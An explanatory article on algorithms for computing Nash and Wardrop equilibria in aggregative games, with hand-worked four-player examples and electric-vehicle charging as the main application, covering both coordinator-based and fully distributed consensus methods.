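# Computing Nash equilibria in aggregative games: coordinator-based and fully distributed methods

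## What is an aggregative game, and what does finding its equilibrium take?

In game theory, a game has several decision-makers, called players, who each choose an action, and each player's cost depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In an aggregative game, a player's cost depends only on its own action and an aggregate of all actions, usually their total or average. The standard modern example is overnight charging of electric cars. The price of power at two in the morning depends on how much all the cars draw in total at that hour, so an owner's cost doesn't depend on which of the other cars are drawing it.

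Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of competition was an aggregative game before the term existed. In his model, each firm chooses how much of the same good to produce, total output determines the price, and each firm's profit is its revenue at that price minus its production costs. Reinhard Selten described aggregative games as a distinct class in a German monograph in 1970. Luis Corchón developed a general theory of them in 1994, with conditions under which the equilibrium is unique and a new entrant raises total output while every incumbent produces less. Engineers took up the subject later, mostly to find out how a large number of cars, phones or routers can reach the equilibrium by themselves when none of them has a full description of the game.

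*Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues, 2017) defines the charging game in full. Each car chooses a charging rate between zero and its own maximum for every time slot of the night, and must take in enough energy overall to reach the charge its owner wants. Its cost is its electricity bill, which is the sum over all slots of its charging rate times a price that rises with the ratio of total demand (households included) to generating capacity. The grid also limits the average charging rate across cars in each slot. In the paper's simulation of 100 cars over 24 slots, a limit of 0.55 kW per car binds in the middle of the night.

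### A game with four players

A version with one time slot and four players is small enough to solve by hand. Player i picks a number x_i, the aggregate is the average x̄ = (x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)/4, and player i's cost is

J_i = ½x_i² + 4x̄x_i − b_i x_i, with b = (8, 10, 14, 16).

Player i buys x_i units at a price of 4x̄ each. A unit is worth b_i to player i, and the term ½x_i² makes large actions increasingly expensive, as battery wear would. Actions may be any real number, and a negative action means selling power back. The same formula fits four Cournot firms, with 4x̄ as their total output and a market price that falls by one for each extra unit on sale. The formula is the one-dimensional case of a quadratic cost that Paccagnan and colleagues analyse.

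A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions from which no player can lower its own cost by changing its action alone. To find it, differentiate each player's cost with respect to that player's own action. The product 4x̄x_i needs some care, since x_i also sits inside x̄: one more unit from player i raises the average by a quarter and the price by 1, on all x_i units. The slope is therefore

F_i = x_i + 4x̄ + x_i − b_i = 2x_i + 4x̄ − b_i.

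The list F = (F_1, F_2, F_3, F_4) is the game's pseudo-gradient. It is called "pseudo" because each entry is the derivative of a different function, so F need not be the gradient of any single function.

With no limits on actions, every player minimizes its cost exactly when every F_i is zero, which means x_i = (b_i − 4x̄)/2. The mean of b is 12, so averaging both sides over the players gives x̄ = (12 − 4x̄)/2. Hence x̄ = 2, and the equilibrium is (0, 1, 3, 4). Selten's monograph already used this method of writing each player's action as a function of the aggregate alone and then summing over the players, which here reduces four equations to one.

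We can check the answer with player 4, whose cost at equilibrium is 8 + 32 − 64 = −24 (a negative cost is a net benefit). If it alone moves from 4 to 5, the average rises to 2.25 and its cost rises to −22.5. If it alone moves from 4 to 3, the average falls to 1.75 and its cost also rises to −22.5.

### From equilibrium to a property of F

Once actions have limits, slopes no longer have to vanish. A car already charging at its maximum may still want more. The right condition is that no permitted move goes downhill: at an equilibrium x⋆, player i's slope satisfies F_i(x⋆)(y − x_i⋆) ≥ 0 for every action y open to it. If the player's cost is convex in its own action (the curve bends upwards everywhere), this first-order test is enough to guarantee a true minimum. Adding the conditions for all players gives

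F(x⋆) · (x − x⋆) ≥ 0 for every permitted list of actions x,

where the dot means "multiply matching entries and add". Mathematicians call this a variational inequality. The argument also runs backwards when each player's limits are its own affair: choose an x that differs from x⋆ in one player's entry only, and every other term drops out, which leaves that player's own condition. Paccagnan, Kamgarpour and Lygeros, in *On Aggregative and Mean Field Games with Applications to Electricity Markets*, state the result as an equivalence for closed, convex action sets and costs that are convex and continuously differentiable in the player's own action. So a set of interlocking minimisation problems becomes one problem about one map, and the properties of F determine whether a solution exists, whether it is unique and whether simple methods reach it.

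The map F is monotone if (F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≥ 0 for any two lists of actions x and y. Loosely, this means slopes rise on balance when actions rise. F is strongly monotone with constant μ > 0 if the left side is at least μ‖x − y‖², where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. Slopes then rise at a fixed rate or faster. F is Lipschitz with constant ℓ if ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ ℓ‖x − y‖, which limits how fast slopes can change.

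Two test moves give the constants μ and ℓ for the four-player game. If player 1 adds a unit and player 2 drops one, the average doesn't change and their slopes change by 2 and −2, so F changes by twice the move. If all four players add a unit, each slope rises by 6 (2 from the player's own action and 4 from the average), so F changes by six times the move. No move changes F by a factor smaller than 2 or larger than 6, so ℓ = 6. For a general move d, the left side of the monotonicity condition is 2‖d‖² + (d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4)², which is never below 2‖d‖², so μ = 2.

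These two numbers matter for the obvious way to look for an equilibrium, in which each player repeatedly takes a small step against its own slope, from x_i to x_i − γF_i(x), with step size γ. When F is strongly monotone and Lipschitz, each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by at most 1 − 2γμ + γ²ℓ², which is below one for small enough γ. *On the Convergence of Discrete-Time Primal-Dual Algorithm for Distributed GNE Seeking* (Li, Pavel and colleagues, 2026) still assumes both properties throughout, as does much of the literature.

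Monotonicity alone is not enough for this method. Take two players with costs x_1x_2 and −x_1x_2, so that F = (x_2, −x_1). The map is monotone and the only equilibrium is (0, 0), but F is always perpendicular to the line from the current point to the equilibrium, so each step of size γ multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by √(1 + γ²). The players spiral outwards however small their steps. Without monotonicity, there can also be more than one equilibrium. Paccagnan, Kamgarpour and Lygeros give a game in which two players choose numbers between 0 and 1 and both have cost x_1x_2. Every pair in which at least one player chooses 0 is a Nash equilibrium.

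Many convergence proofs directly use cocoercivity, a condition between monotonicity and strong monotonicity. F is cocoercive with constant β > 0 if (F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≥ β‖F(x) − F(y)‖². This rules out the sideways motion of the spiral, because any change in F must be partly along the direction of the move. Belgioioso and Grammatico (2020), in *Semi-decentralized generalized Nash equilibrium seeking in monotone aggregative games*, note that a strongly monotone and Lipschitz map is always cocoercive with constant μ/ℓ², while a cocoercive map need not be strongly monotone. For the four-player game, μ/ℓ² is 2/36 = 1/18, a third of the true constant, 1/6.

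The gap arises because, in the four-player game, player i's slope changes with player j's action exactly as player j's slope changes with player i's. That symmetry makes F the gradient of a single function, Σx_i² + 8x̄² − Σb_i x_i, and the equilibrium is the point that minimises it. Games with this property are called potential games, and ordinary optimisation methods solve them. Paccagnan and colleagues point out that the Nash pseudo-gradient lacks the property in both of their applications, car charging and route choice, so the small game is somewhat easier to solve than the problems it represents.

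### Shared constraints and common prices

So far each player's limits have applied only to its own actions, but players can also share a constraint. Suppose the power line that feeds the four players can carry 4 units in total, half of what they draw at equilibrium. The actions open to one player then depend on how much the others draw. A Nash equilibrium of a game with a shared constraint is called a generalised Nash equilibrium, and there are usually many of them.

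The even split (1, 1, 1, 1) is an equilibrium. The line is full, so no player can raise its action alone, and the slopes (−2, −4, −8, −10) are all negative, so no player wants to lower its action either. The list (−1, 0, 2, 3) is also an equilibrium, because it fills the line too and every player's slope is −6.

The two equilibria differ in the prices needed to sustain them. Suppose the physical limit were replaced by a charge per unit that left no player wanting to change its choice. The even split would need a different charge for each player (2, 4, 8 and 10). The second equilibrium would need a single charge, λ = 6, found by setting 2x_i + 4 + λ = b_i for each player and summing over the players. An equilibrium in which all players face the same price for each constraint is called a variational equilibrium, which Li and colleagues interpret as "no price discrimination". The price is positive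 only if the limit binds. If the line could carry 8 units or more, λ would be zero and the equilibrium would again be (0, 1, 3, 4).

The name comes from the variational inequality, which is stricter than the Nash condition when players share a constraint. Suppose x⋆ is the even split, and one unit moves from player 1 to player 4, giving (0, 1, 1, 2). The line can carry this load, but F(x⋆) · (x − x⋆) = 2 − 10 = −8, so the even split fails the inequality. The exchange doesn't violate the Nash condition, because neither player could make it alone. If x⋆ is (−1, 0, 2, 3) instead, the same expression equals −6 times the change in the total, which cannot rise, so the expression is never negative and the inequality holds. Every solution of the variational inequality is a generalised Nash equilibrium, but not every generalised Nash equilibrium solves the variational inequality. Belgioioso and Grammatico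 warn that replacing the generalised Nash problem with the variational inequality loses most solutions, and in some games all of them.

One reason to settle for variational equilibria is convenience, since strong monotonicity makes the variational equilibrium unique, whereas the generalised equilibria of the four-player game fill a three-dimensional region. Paccagnan and colleagues add that an equal split of the burden is the natural default because every player has equal weight in the average, and that unequal weights would need only a small change to the method. Equal prices may still seem unfair. In the example, each player gives up exactly one unit, including player 1, which drew no power to begin with and now sells power to make room for the rest. The price also may not be unique, even when the actions are. Paccagnan and colleagues derive a sufficient condition for a unique price, arguing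 that owners may be reluctant to join a scheme with an ambiguous penalty.

### Players too small to matter

Each of the four players takes into account that changing its action shifts the average by a quarter of that change, which adds the second x_i in F_i. One car among a hundred thousand has almost no effect on the average. A Wardrop equilibrium is a set of actions from which no player can lower its cost if it treats the average as fixed. The slope of player i's cost is then x_i + 4x̄ − b_i, and setting all four slopes to zero gives x̄ = 2.4 and actions (−1.6, 0.4, 4.4, 6.4).

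With four players, the Wardrop equilibrium approximates the Nash equilibrium poorly. Player 4 could cut its cost from about −20.5 to about −27.3 by lowering its strategy to 4.27. The approximation improves as the number of players grows. If every player is copied equally often until there are M players, the Nash average becomes 12/(5 + 4/M). This is 2 for four players, about 2.35 for 40 and about 2.395 for 400, approaching the Wardrop average of 2.4.

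Paccagnan and colleagues prove this kind of convergence for aggregative games in general. Let R bound the size of any action and L₂ bound the sensitivity of a player's cost to the average. Then at a Wardrop equilibrium no player can gain more than 2RL₂/M by deviating. If one of the two pseudo-gradients is also strongly monotone with constant α, the distance between the variational Nash and Wardrop equilibria is at most L₂/(α√M). The proofs need a common bound on all players' actions. Cars with a maximum charging rate satisfy this condition, but the four-player game has unlimited actions, so it requires the direct calculation above. In their charging simulations, the gap between the two averages started well below the bound and shrank at about the predicted rate of 1/√M.

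*Nonsmooth Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints and Infinitely Many Classes of Players* (2018) considers a continuum of players and studies how variational Nash equilibria of finite games approach the variational Wardrop equilibrium in that limit. The ordinary generalised Nash equilibrium has no counterpart there, because a single player has no influence on the aggregate. The Wardrop equilibrium also has a practical advantage, since a player must know the number of players to compute its Nash slope but not its Wardrop slope.

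### Who knows what, and who talks to whom

Anyone who knows all four values of b can solve the four-player game in one line. This is centralised computation, in which one computer collects every player's cost function and limits, computes the equilibrium and sends out the actions. Collecting this information is the hard part. Paccagnan and colleagues cite privacy and the size of the problem for large populations as reasons to avoid centralised computation.

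An aggregative game makes it possible to avoid this problem because the only outside information a player needs is the average action. For example, player 3's slope is 2x_3 + 4x̄ − 14. Player 3 knows its own action, x_3, and its own constant, 14, so it is missing only the average, x̄. The remaining designs differ in how they provide that average to the players.

In a semi-decentralised design, the players communicate only with a coordinator. The coordinator gathers their actions, or only the sum, and broadcasts the average along with a multiplier for each shared constraint. The players then update their actions, using steps much like the gradient step above, and report again. The coordinator doesn't need to know the players' cost functions and doesn't choose their actions.

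In a fully distributed design there is no coordinator, and each player exchanges messages only with its neighbours on a network. The players therefore have partial-decision information, meaning that they cannot observe the aggregate and have to estimate it. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Constrained Aggregative Games* (2025) points out that a player cannot evaluate even its own cost until it has such an estimate. Simply averaging the actions a player can see can fail. If the game is at equilibrium and player 3 hears only from players 2 and 4, the average of the three actions it can see is 8/3, not 2. It would compute a slope of 2.67 where the true slope is zero, and would leave the equilibrium. Carnevale, Fabiani and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed equilibrium seeking in aggregative games*, give each player a tracking mechanism, an update that lets its local estimate follow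 the true aggregate as actions change.

| Design | Who works out the actions | How a player gets the aggregate | Who exchanges messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | One computer that knows all costs and limits | It does not need it | Every player with that computer |
| Semi-decentralised | Each player, for itself | From the coordinator's broadcast | Every player with the coordinator |
| Fully distributed | Each player, for itself | By its own estimate | Neighbours with each other |

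Titles and abstracts are an unreliable guide to which design a paper studies, because "decentralized" is used for designs both with and without a coordinator. Belgioioso and Grammatico call designs with a coordinator "semi-decentralized" and those without one "distributed". Paccagnan and colleagues call their algorithms "decentralized", although a central operator gathers and broadcasts information at every step. Paccagnan, Kamgarpour and Lygeros use the same label for an algorithm that also has a central aggregator. In *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (2025), even the "fully decentralized" model has a coordinator, which sends every player a target value. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) uses "decentralized" for players who learn from local information without central coordination, in games whose state changes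 over time.

Li and colleagues call their basic algorithm "distributed" because players settle the common price by communicating only with neighbours, but it assumes that every player already knows the actions of all the others. They reserve "fully distributed" for the version without that assumption. A reader therefore has to check separately whether an algorithm uses a central node and whether its players know the true aggregate.

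## How does a coordinator lead the players to equilibrium?

In the simplest coordinator-based method, the coordinator broadcasts the current average, each player takes a gradient step, and the coordinator collects the new actions before repeating the loop. Paccagnan, Kamgarpour and Lygeros give this method for games with quadratic costs. Every player needs to know the number of players and the shared step size before the loop starts.

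Suppose the four players start at zero and use a step size of ¼. Player i then replaces x_i by x_i − ¼(2x_i + 4x̄ − b_i), which simplifies to ½x_i − x̄ + ¼b_i.

| Round | Average broadcast | Actions after the round | Distance to (0, 1, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 5.10 |
| 1 | 0 | (2, 2.5, 3.5, 4) | 2.55 |
| 2 | 3 | (0, 0.75, 2.25, 3) | 1.27 |
| 3 | 1.5 | (0.5, 1.375, 3.125, 4) | 0.64 |

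With a step of ¼, the error halves every round because the game's constants are 2 and 6. Each round multiplies the part of the error that does not affect the average by 1 − 2/4 = ½, and the part that all the players share by 1 − 6/4 = −½. Because the second factor is negative, the average alternates below and above its equilibrium value of 2, running 0, 3, 1.5, 2.25 and so on. After 14 rounds, the error is less than a ten-thousandth of its initial size.

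The best step size for this game is ¼. With smaller steps the players adjust too slowly, and with larger ones the average overshoots more. At ⅓ the average jumps between 0 and 4 forever. The general guarantee for strongly monotone games covers only steps below 2μ/ℓ² = 1/9. Paccagnan, Kamgarpour and Lygeros use the structure of the quadratic game to derive a limit that equals ⅓ here and rises towards 0.4 in a large population of the same four types of player. They point out that the standard theorem, applied directly, gives a limit that shrinks like 1/M for M players, which would make the method useless for a large fleet.

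A player with limits on its own actions follows each step with a projection, which moves it to the nearest action it is allowed to take. If player 4 could draw at most 3 units, it would report 3 after the first round instead of 4. The coordinator doesn't need to know about this limit.

### Answering the average with a best response

Some earlier schemes required each player to do more work per round. In *Decentralized Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Constrained Deterministic Mean Field Control* (Grammatico, Parise and colleagues, 2014), the coordinator broadcasts a guess z of the players' average action, and each player responds with the action that would be best for it if the average were z. The coordinator then averages the responses and uses the result to form its next guess.

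In the four-player game, the guesses diverge if the coordinator uses each average answer as its next guess, because every player overreacts to the same signal at the same time. Player i's cost-minimizing answer to z is b_i − 4z, so the average answer is 12 − 4z, and the guesses run 0, 12, −36, 156.

Grammatico and colleagues get around this by blending the old guess with the new answer. They prove convergence for three rules, with weaker conditions on the players' responses as the blending gets more cautious:

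- Using the average answer directly works if the responses always bring two different guesses closer together (or satisfy a related condition, firm nonexpansiveness).
- A blend with fixed weights works if the responses never push two guesses further apart.
- A blend in which the weight on the new answer shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the weights add up to infinity, also works for some responses that do push guesses apart.

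Only the last of these guarantees convergence in the four-player game. With weights ½, ⅓, ¼ and ⅕, the guesses run 0, 6, 0, 3, 2.4, and the players' responses to 2.4 produce 2.4 again, so it is the equilibrium. The guesses reach it exactly only because ⅕ happens to be the ideal weight for this game. The drawback of shrinking weights is that they are slower. Their known error bounds fall more and more slowly, while those for the direct rule fall by a fixed factor each round.

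The answer, 2.4, is the Wardrop average rather than the Nash average of 2, because each player treated z as fixed. Grammatico and colleagues argue that exact best responses would require the coordinator to send each player a different number, the average contribution of everyone else. Paccagnan, Kamgarpour and Lygeros reach the exact Nash equilibrium with the same single broadcast, since each player can calculate its own effect on the average from its own action and M.

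The same overreaction appears in car charging. If each car minimises its bill at the announced prices, all the cars charge in the cheapest hours, which then become the expensive ones. Grammatico and colleagues reduce this effect by adding an artificial penalty, with weight δ, for deviating from the average charging profile. The direct rule is guaranteed to converge only if δ is more than a quarter of the rate at which the price rises with the average charging rate, while the rule with shrinking weights converges for any positive δ. In their simulation with δ = 10⁻⁴, the direct rule cycled indefinitely, while the rule with shrinking weights led the cars to fill the overnight trough in demand. The gradient method of Paccagnan, Kamgarpour and Lygeros needs no artificial penalty, which is a good reason to prefer it.

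### Adding a price for the shared line

None of this enforces a shared constraint. For that the coordinator also broadcasts a price λ, which it raises when the players together exceed the limit and lowers when they leave room. The standard way to do this is the preconditioned forward-backward algorithm. Belgioioso and Grammatico state it for aggregative games as follows, with A_i for the amount of the shared resource that one unit of player i's action uses, and c_i for player i's share of the limit. (They write b_i for this share, a letter the four-player game already uses.) In round k:

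1. The coordinator broadcasts the average x̄^k and the price λ^k.
2. Player i computes y_i = x_i^k − γ_i(F_i(x^k) + A_i λ^k), a gradient step that includes the price.
3. Player i moves to the allowed action nearest to y_i, which becomes x_i^{k+1}.
4. Player i reports x_i^{k+1} and the number d_i = 2A_i x_i^{k+1} − A_i x_i^k − c_i.
5. The coordinator sets λ^{k+1} to λ^k plus τ times the average of the d_i, or to zero if that would be negative.

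Belgioioso and Grammatico call the average of the d_i the "reflected violation" of the constraint. The plain violation would use A_i x_i^{k+1} − c_i. The reflected version adds the latest change in demand once more, so the price also responds to how demand is changing. The players can split the limit into shares c_i in any way, because only the total matters. A player whose private cost has kinks replaces the projection in step 3 with a small optimisation problem of its own.

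Suppose the four players draw 0, 1, 3 and 4 units, 8 in total, when the line's capacity drops to 4. Each player uses a step of ⅕, and the coordinator starts from a price of zero and uses a price step τ of ½.

In the first round no player moves, because every slope is zero and so is the price. The reflected violation averages (16 − 8 − 4)/4 = 1, so the price rises to 0.5. In the second round each player cuts its draw by 0.1, which brings the total to 7.6. The plain violation now averages 0.9, but the reflected violation averages only 0.8 because demand is falling. The price rises to 0.9. In the third round the total falls to 7.36 and the price rises to 1.29. The players are moving toward the variational equilibrium, which is (−1, 0, 2, 3) with a price of 6.

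They converge slowly. The price takes 59 rounds to come within 1% of 6, whereas without the line limit seven rounds cut the error by 99%. The line is also overloaded during these rounds, because the price only has its full effect at the end. So the rounds have to be a negotiation that finishes before anyone draws power.

Part of the slowness comes from step sizes that are smaller than necessary. The published rule is to pick a number δ above 1/(2β), where β is the cocoercivity constant of F, and keep γ_i at or below 1/(‖A_i‖ + δ) and τ at or below M/(Σ‖A_i‖ + δ). In the four-player game, β is 1/6, and δ = 4 gives the steps used above. Belgioioso and Grammatico (2018), in *Projected-gradient algorithms for generalized equilibrium seeking in Aggregative Games*, derive a looser limit for the same updates. With the true β, this limit allows a price step of up to 2 in this example, and a price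 step of 1.6 cuts the number of rounds from 59 to 22.

The 2018 paper also explains where the reflection comes from. At equilibrium, the actions and the price must together satisfy a set of conditions. A forward-backward method splits these conditions, handling the slopes F with an ordinary ("forward") step from the current point, and the limits and the price with a "backward" step, whose conditions must hold at the new point. Applied directly, the backward step would make the players' new actions and the new price depend on each other, so everyone would have to solve for both at once.

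The preconditioning matrix removes this circularity by changing how distance between successive points is measured. Its off-diagonal entries, −A, cancel the new price out of the players' update and leave the old one, so the players can move first. The same entries add A(x^{k+1} − x^k), the reflection, to the coordinator's update. Belgioioso and Grammatico show that, when all step sizes are equal, the result is identical to the asymmetric projection algorithm that Paccagnan and colleagues used for the charging game.

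### When gradient steps go in circles

The convergence proof needs F to be cocoercive, which it isn't in some monotone games. For example, it isn't in the two-player game with costs x_1x_2 and −x_1x_2, where the iterates spiral outwards. (This is technically an aggregative game, since with two players x_2 = 2x̄ − x_1.) Shrinking the step size γ over time doesn't help, because each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by √(1 + γ²), which is never below one.

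It is easy to assume wrongly that monotonicity is enough for a class of forward-backward algorithms to converge. *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in a Class of Convex Games* (2017) thanks Sergio Grammatico for pointing out a publication showing that it is not. The publication exposed a bug in the convergence proof of an earlier algorithm by the same authors, who then replaced monotonicity with stronger conditions.

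There are four main remedies, and the two-player game is small enough to compare them by hand.

**Regularisation** adds a small multiple εx_i to each player's slope, which makes F strongly monotone. With ε = 0.1 the two players do spiral inwards, but even the best step size shrinks their distance from the equilibrium by only 0.5% per round. In most games the extra term also moves the equilibrium. In the four-player game, for example, it would shift the average from 2 to 1.967. So ε has to fall to zero over time, and the step size has to fall faster than ε. Belgioioso and Grammatico attribute the method's slowness in practice to these two declines.

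**The proximal-point method** uses the slopes at the players' new point instead of their current one, so x^{k+1} = x^k − γF(x^{k+1}). In the two-player game, each step divides the distance to the equilibrium by √(1 + γ²), whereas the ordinary step multiplies it by that factor. However, no player knows the slopes at the new point until everyone has settled on it. Each step is therefore itself a game, with a penalty for moving far from x^k, and the players need many exchanges with the coordinator to solve it. They can solve it approximately, provided the errors over all the steps add up to a finite total.

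**Forward-backward-forward** approximates the same idea with a trial step, which the players report to the coordinator. The coordinator broadcasts the average and price that would result, and the players correct their step using the slopes at the trial point. Each iteration takes two exchanges. In the two-player game, the best step size (about 0.71) shrinks the distance by 13% per iteration.

**Forward-reflected-backward** drops the rehearsal and reuses each player's previous slope instead. Each player uses twice its current slope minus its previous one, 2F_i(x^k) − F_i(x^{k−1}), which estimates the next slope by extrapolating from the last two. The rest of the round, including the reflected violation, is unchanged. With a step of 0.4, the two players' distance to equilibrium eventually shrinks by about 11% per iteration, and each iteration takes one exchange. Belgioioso and Grammatico introduced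 this version for aggregative games with shared constraints in 2020, as the first method for merely monotone games with fixed steps, no inner loop and a single exchange per iteration.

The guarantee has a drawback in games that don't need it, because forward-reflected-backward requires the number δ in the step-size rule to exceed 2ℓ instead of 1/(2β). In the four-player game with the line limit, steps must be below 1/13, compared with ¼ for the preconditioned forward-backward algorithm. It therefore makes sense to check for cocoercivity first.

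### How the methods compare

The table below follows the comparison by Belgioioso and Grammatico. Its last row shows another method from the same paper, for games with a linear price.

| Method | Requirement on the game | Step sizes | Exchanges per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric projection | Strongly monotone | Fixed, the same for everyone | 1 |
| Preconditioned forward-backward | Cocoercive | Fixed, may differ between players | 1 |
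| Iterative regularisation | Monotone | Shrinking to zero | 1 |
| Proximal-point | Monotone | Fixed, may differ between players | No fixed limit (inner loop) |
| Forward-backward-forward | Monotone | Fixed, may differ between players | 2 |
| Forward-reflected-backward | Monotone | Fixed, may differ between players | 1 |
| Customised proximal-point | Monotone, with a linear price | Fixed, each player sets its own from local data | 1 |

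With equal steps, the top two rows describe the same updates, and the second row has weaker requirements because its proof is better. Where steps "may differ between players", choosing them is still difficult in practice because their upper limit depends on β or ℓ, which are properties of the whole game that no single player knows.

The customised proximal-point method avoids this difficulty. It applies when each player's cost is a private part plus a price that rises linearly with the average, and the price matrix is symmetric, as in the four-player game. Belgioioso and Grammatico choose the preconditioning matrix so that the inner game splits into separate problems, one per player, which the players solve in a single pass. Each player can then set its step from the price rule, M and its own use of the shared resource. In the four-player game without the line limit, any step below ⅓ is safe,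 and steps just under ⅓ shrink the error by about a third per round. This is slower than halving the error each round, but the players don't need to know μ or ℓ.

Belgioioso and Grammatico also add ways to speed up these methods. Inertia pushes each new point a little further in the direction of the last move. Alternating inertia does so every other round. Over-relaxation stretches each step by a factor of up to 2. In the four-player game, the customised method with a factor of 1.5 again halves the error each round.

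### Results from simulated car charging

To compare the methods, Belgioioso and Grammatico simulated the charging game over 24 intervals. They drew each car's energy needs, charging limits and private costs at random. In the first experiment, the price rose with demand to the power 1.5. They ran forward-backward-forward and forward-reflected-backward on fleets of 50 to 200 cars, ten times for each fleet size. Each run stopped when the actions were within a relative error of 10⁻⁴.

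Forward-reflected-backward needed at least five times fewer iterations on average than forward-backward-forward. It also uses half as many exchanges per iteration, so it needed about ten times fewer communication rounds. Its speed didn't seem to depend on the number of cars, while forward-backward-forward was sensitive to it.

The step-size rules probably explain some of this big gap between two methods with the same assumptions. The step-size limit for forward-backward-forward depends on the size of the whole constraint matrix, which in this problem grows like √M and reaches about 14 for 200 cars. The limit for forward-reflected-backward depends only on one car's part of the matrix, which has size 1. A sharper rule for forward-backward-forward might narrow the gap, although the method would still need its second exchange. The experiment also targeted a Wardrop equilibrium, because the paper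 establishes monotonicity with this price only for the slopes that ignore a car's own effect on the average.

The second experiment used a linear price and quadratic private costs, which made F strongly monotone, so the methods could seek the exact Nash equilibrium, this time to a relative error of 10⁻⁶. On average, the customised proximal-point method was faster than preconditioned forward-backward, and its over-relaxed version was the fastest of all when the cars differed. With identical cars, the customised method needed less than half as many rounds as preconditioned forward-backward, and its over-relaxed and alternating-inertia versions both finished in under 50 rounds regardless of fleet size.

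The figure of 50 rounds is a best case, since the cars in real fleets are not identical and all the methods were slower on mixed fleets. In this experiment, the number of rounds barely grew with the number of cars, which seems a more robust result. The coordinator's broadcast also stays the same size, one average and one set of prices, however many players receive it. The incoming reports do grow with the number of players, which matters when links are congested.

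### Other uses of the coordinator

Belgioioso and Grammatico (2018), in *A Douglas-Rachford Splitting for Semi-decentralized Equilibrium Seeking in Generalized Aggregative Games*, treat the coordinator as an extra player with zero cost, whose only action is a number σ that must equal the average. Each player also keeps its own contribution to the shared constraint, A_i x_i − c_i, as a separate variable, so the coordinator handles only averages. The method computes Wardrop equilibria with fixed step sizes and no inner loop, and it was faster than forward-backward methods in a small resource-allocation example.

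It allows costs with kinks that depend on the average, which forward-backward methods and their variants do not. However, its monotonicity condition must hold even when σ varies independently of the actions. The four-player game violates this condition when the coordinator's cost is zero. If player 1's action falls by one unit while σ rises by one, player 1's slope rises by 3, so the monotonicity product is −3.

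Shared constraints can also link one hour to the next. *Generalized Stochastic Dynamic Aggregative Game for Demand-Side Management in Microgrids* (Yadollahi, Kebriaei and Soudjani, 2023) models households that share a battery charged by renewable energy and communicate only with a coordinator. Energy that one household takes from the battery in the evening is unavailable to all of them later that night, so the battery's charge limits couple all the households across all the hours.

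Sunshine and demand are also uncertain, so the model requires the battery to stay within its limits with a chosen probability. Yadollahi and colleagues replace each of these requirements with a stricter, fixed limit that guarantees it is met. This turns the problem into an ordinary aggregative game with linear shared constraints, and they propose a semi-decentralised algorithm to solve it. The households settle the whole plan a day ahead, so the algorithm is suitable even though its early rounds may break the limits.

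In *Social Optimization in Noncooperative Games under Central Regulation* (2025), the coordinator is a regulator with its own aim. It sends the players two slightly different values of a policy parameter. For each value, the players find an approximate equilibrium themselves with a fully distributed method and report their actions. The regulator compares the two outcomes to decide which way to move the parameter, so it must wait for two equilibrium searches to finish before each step.

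*Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* examines how little a coordinator needs to know to steer players towards a chosen outcome. A coordinator that knows nothing about the players' costs can still measure how far the present outcome falls short of its goal, but it has no general rule for turning that gap into a separate target for each player. The paper suggests that updates using only the gap may work in symmetric games.

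## How can players find the equilibrium by talking only to neighbours?

Without a coordinator, the players have to estimate the average while everyone's actions are still changing. In most methods, each player keeps averaging its estimate with its neighbours' estimates, and corrects its own estimate whenever it changes its action.

### Averaging over a graph

A communication graph has a node for each player and a link between any two players that exchange messages. It is separate from the game. In the four-player game, every player affects the price that everyone pays, including players it has no link to. Suppose the players form a ring, so that player 1 talks to players 2 and 4, player 2 to players 1 and 3, and so on. Players 1 and 3 never exchange messages, and neither do players 2 and 4.

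The entry w_ij of the mixing matrix W is the weight that player i gives to player j's estimate when averaging, and it is zero if i does not hear from j. On the ring, let each player give weight ½ to its own estimate and ¼ to each neighbour's, so the first row of W is (½, ¼, 0, ¼).

Suppose the players keep their actions fixed at the equilibrium (0, 1, 3, 4) while they average their estimates. Each player's first estimate of the average action is its own action.

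| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 1.625 | 1.625 | 2.375 | 2.375 |
| 3 | 1.8125 | 1.8125 | 2.1875 | 2.1875 |

The estimates approach the true average of 2, and from the first round on the gap halves each round. After one round, player 1's estimate does not yet depend on player 3's starting value. After two rounds it does, because players 2 and 4 have passed on what they heard from player 3. The weights after two rounds are the entries of W², and player 1's weights are its first row, (⅜, ¼, ⅛, ¼). With more rounds every entry approaches ¼, so each player's estimate approaches an equal weighting of all four starting values.

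The estimates draw together because each new estimate lies between the lowest and highest of the old ones. The gap between the lowest and highest therefore can't grow, and on a connected graph it eventually shrinks. This guarantees that the players agree, but not that they agree on the right number. For that, the columns of W must sum to one as well as the rows, which makes W doubly stochastic. A column sum is the total influence of one player's estimate on the next round.

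Equal weighting can violate this condition. Suppose player 1 is the hub of a star, the other three players talk only to it, and each player weights all the estimates it has equally, including its own. The hub's estimate then counts twice as much as anyone else's, and the players agree on 1.6 instead of 2. To fix this on a star, the hub and each outer player can give each other's estimates weight ¼ and put the remaining weight on their own.

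### Tracking an average that keeps moving

The players also need the estimates to follow the average as their actions change. The standard tracking update comes from Koshal, Nedić and Shanbhag (2016), in *Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games on Graphs*. Player i keeps an action x_i and an estimate v_i, which starts out equal to x_i. In each round:

1. Player i averages its neighbours' estimates with its own: v̂_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j.
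2. It takes a gradient step, using v̂_i where the true average should be: x_i^new = x_i − γF_i(x_i, v̂_i). If its actions have limits, it moves to the nearest permitted action.
3. It adds its own change in action to the estimate: v_i^new = v̂_i + x_i^new − x_i.

(Koshal and colleagues define the aggregate as the total, so their players multiply v̂_i by the number of players before using it.)

The third step keeps the estimates correct on average. If the estimates sum to the same total as the actions before a round, they still do afterwards:

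Σ_i v_i^new = Σ_i Σ_j w_ij v_j + Σ_i x_i^new − Σ_i x_i
= Σ_j v_j + Σ_i x_i^new − Σ_i x_i = Σ_i x_i^new.

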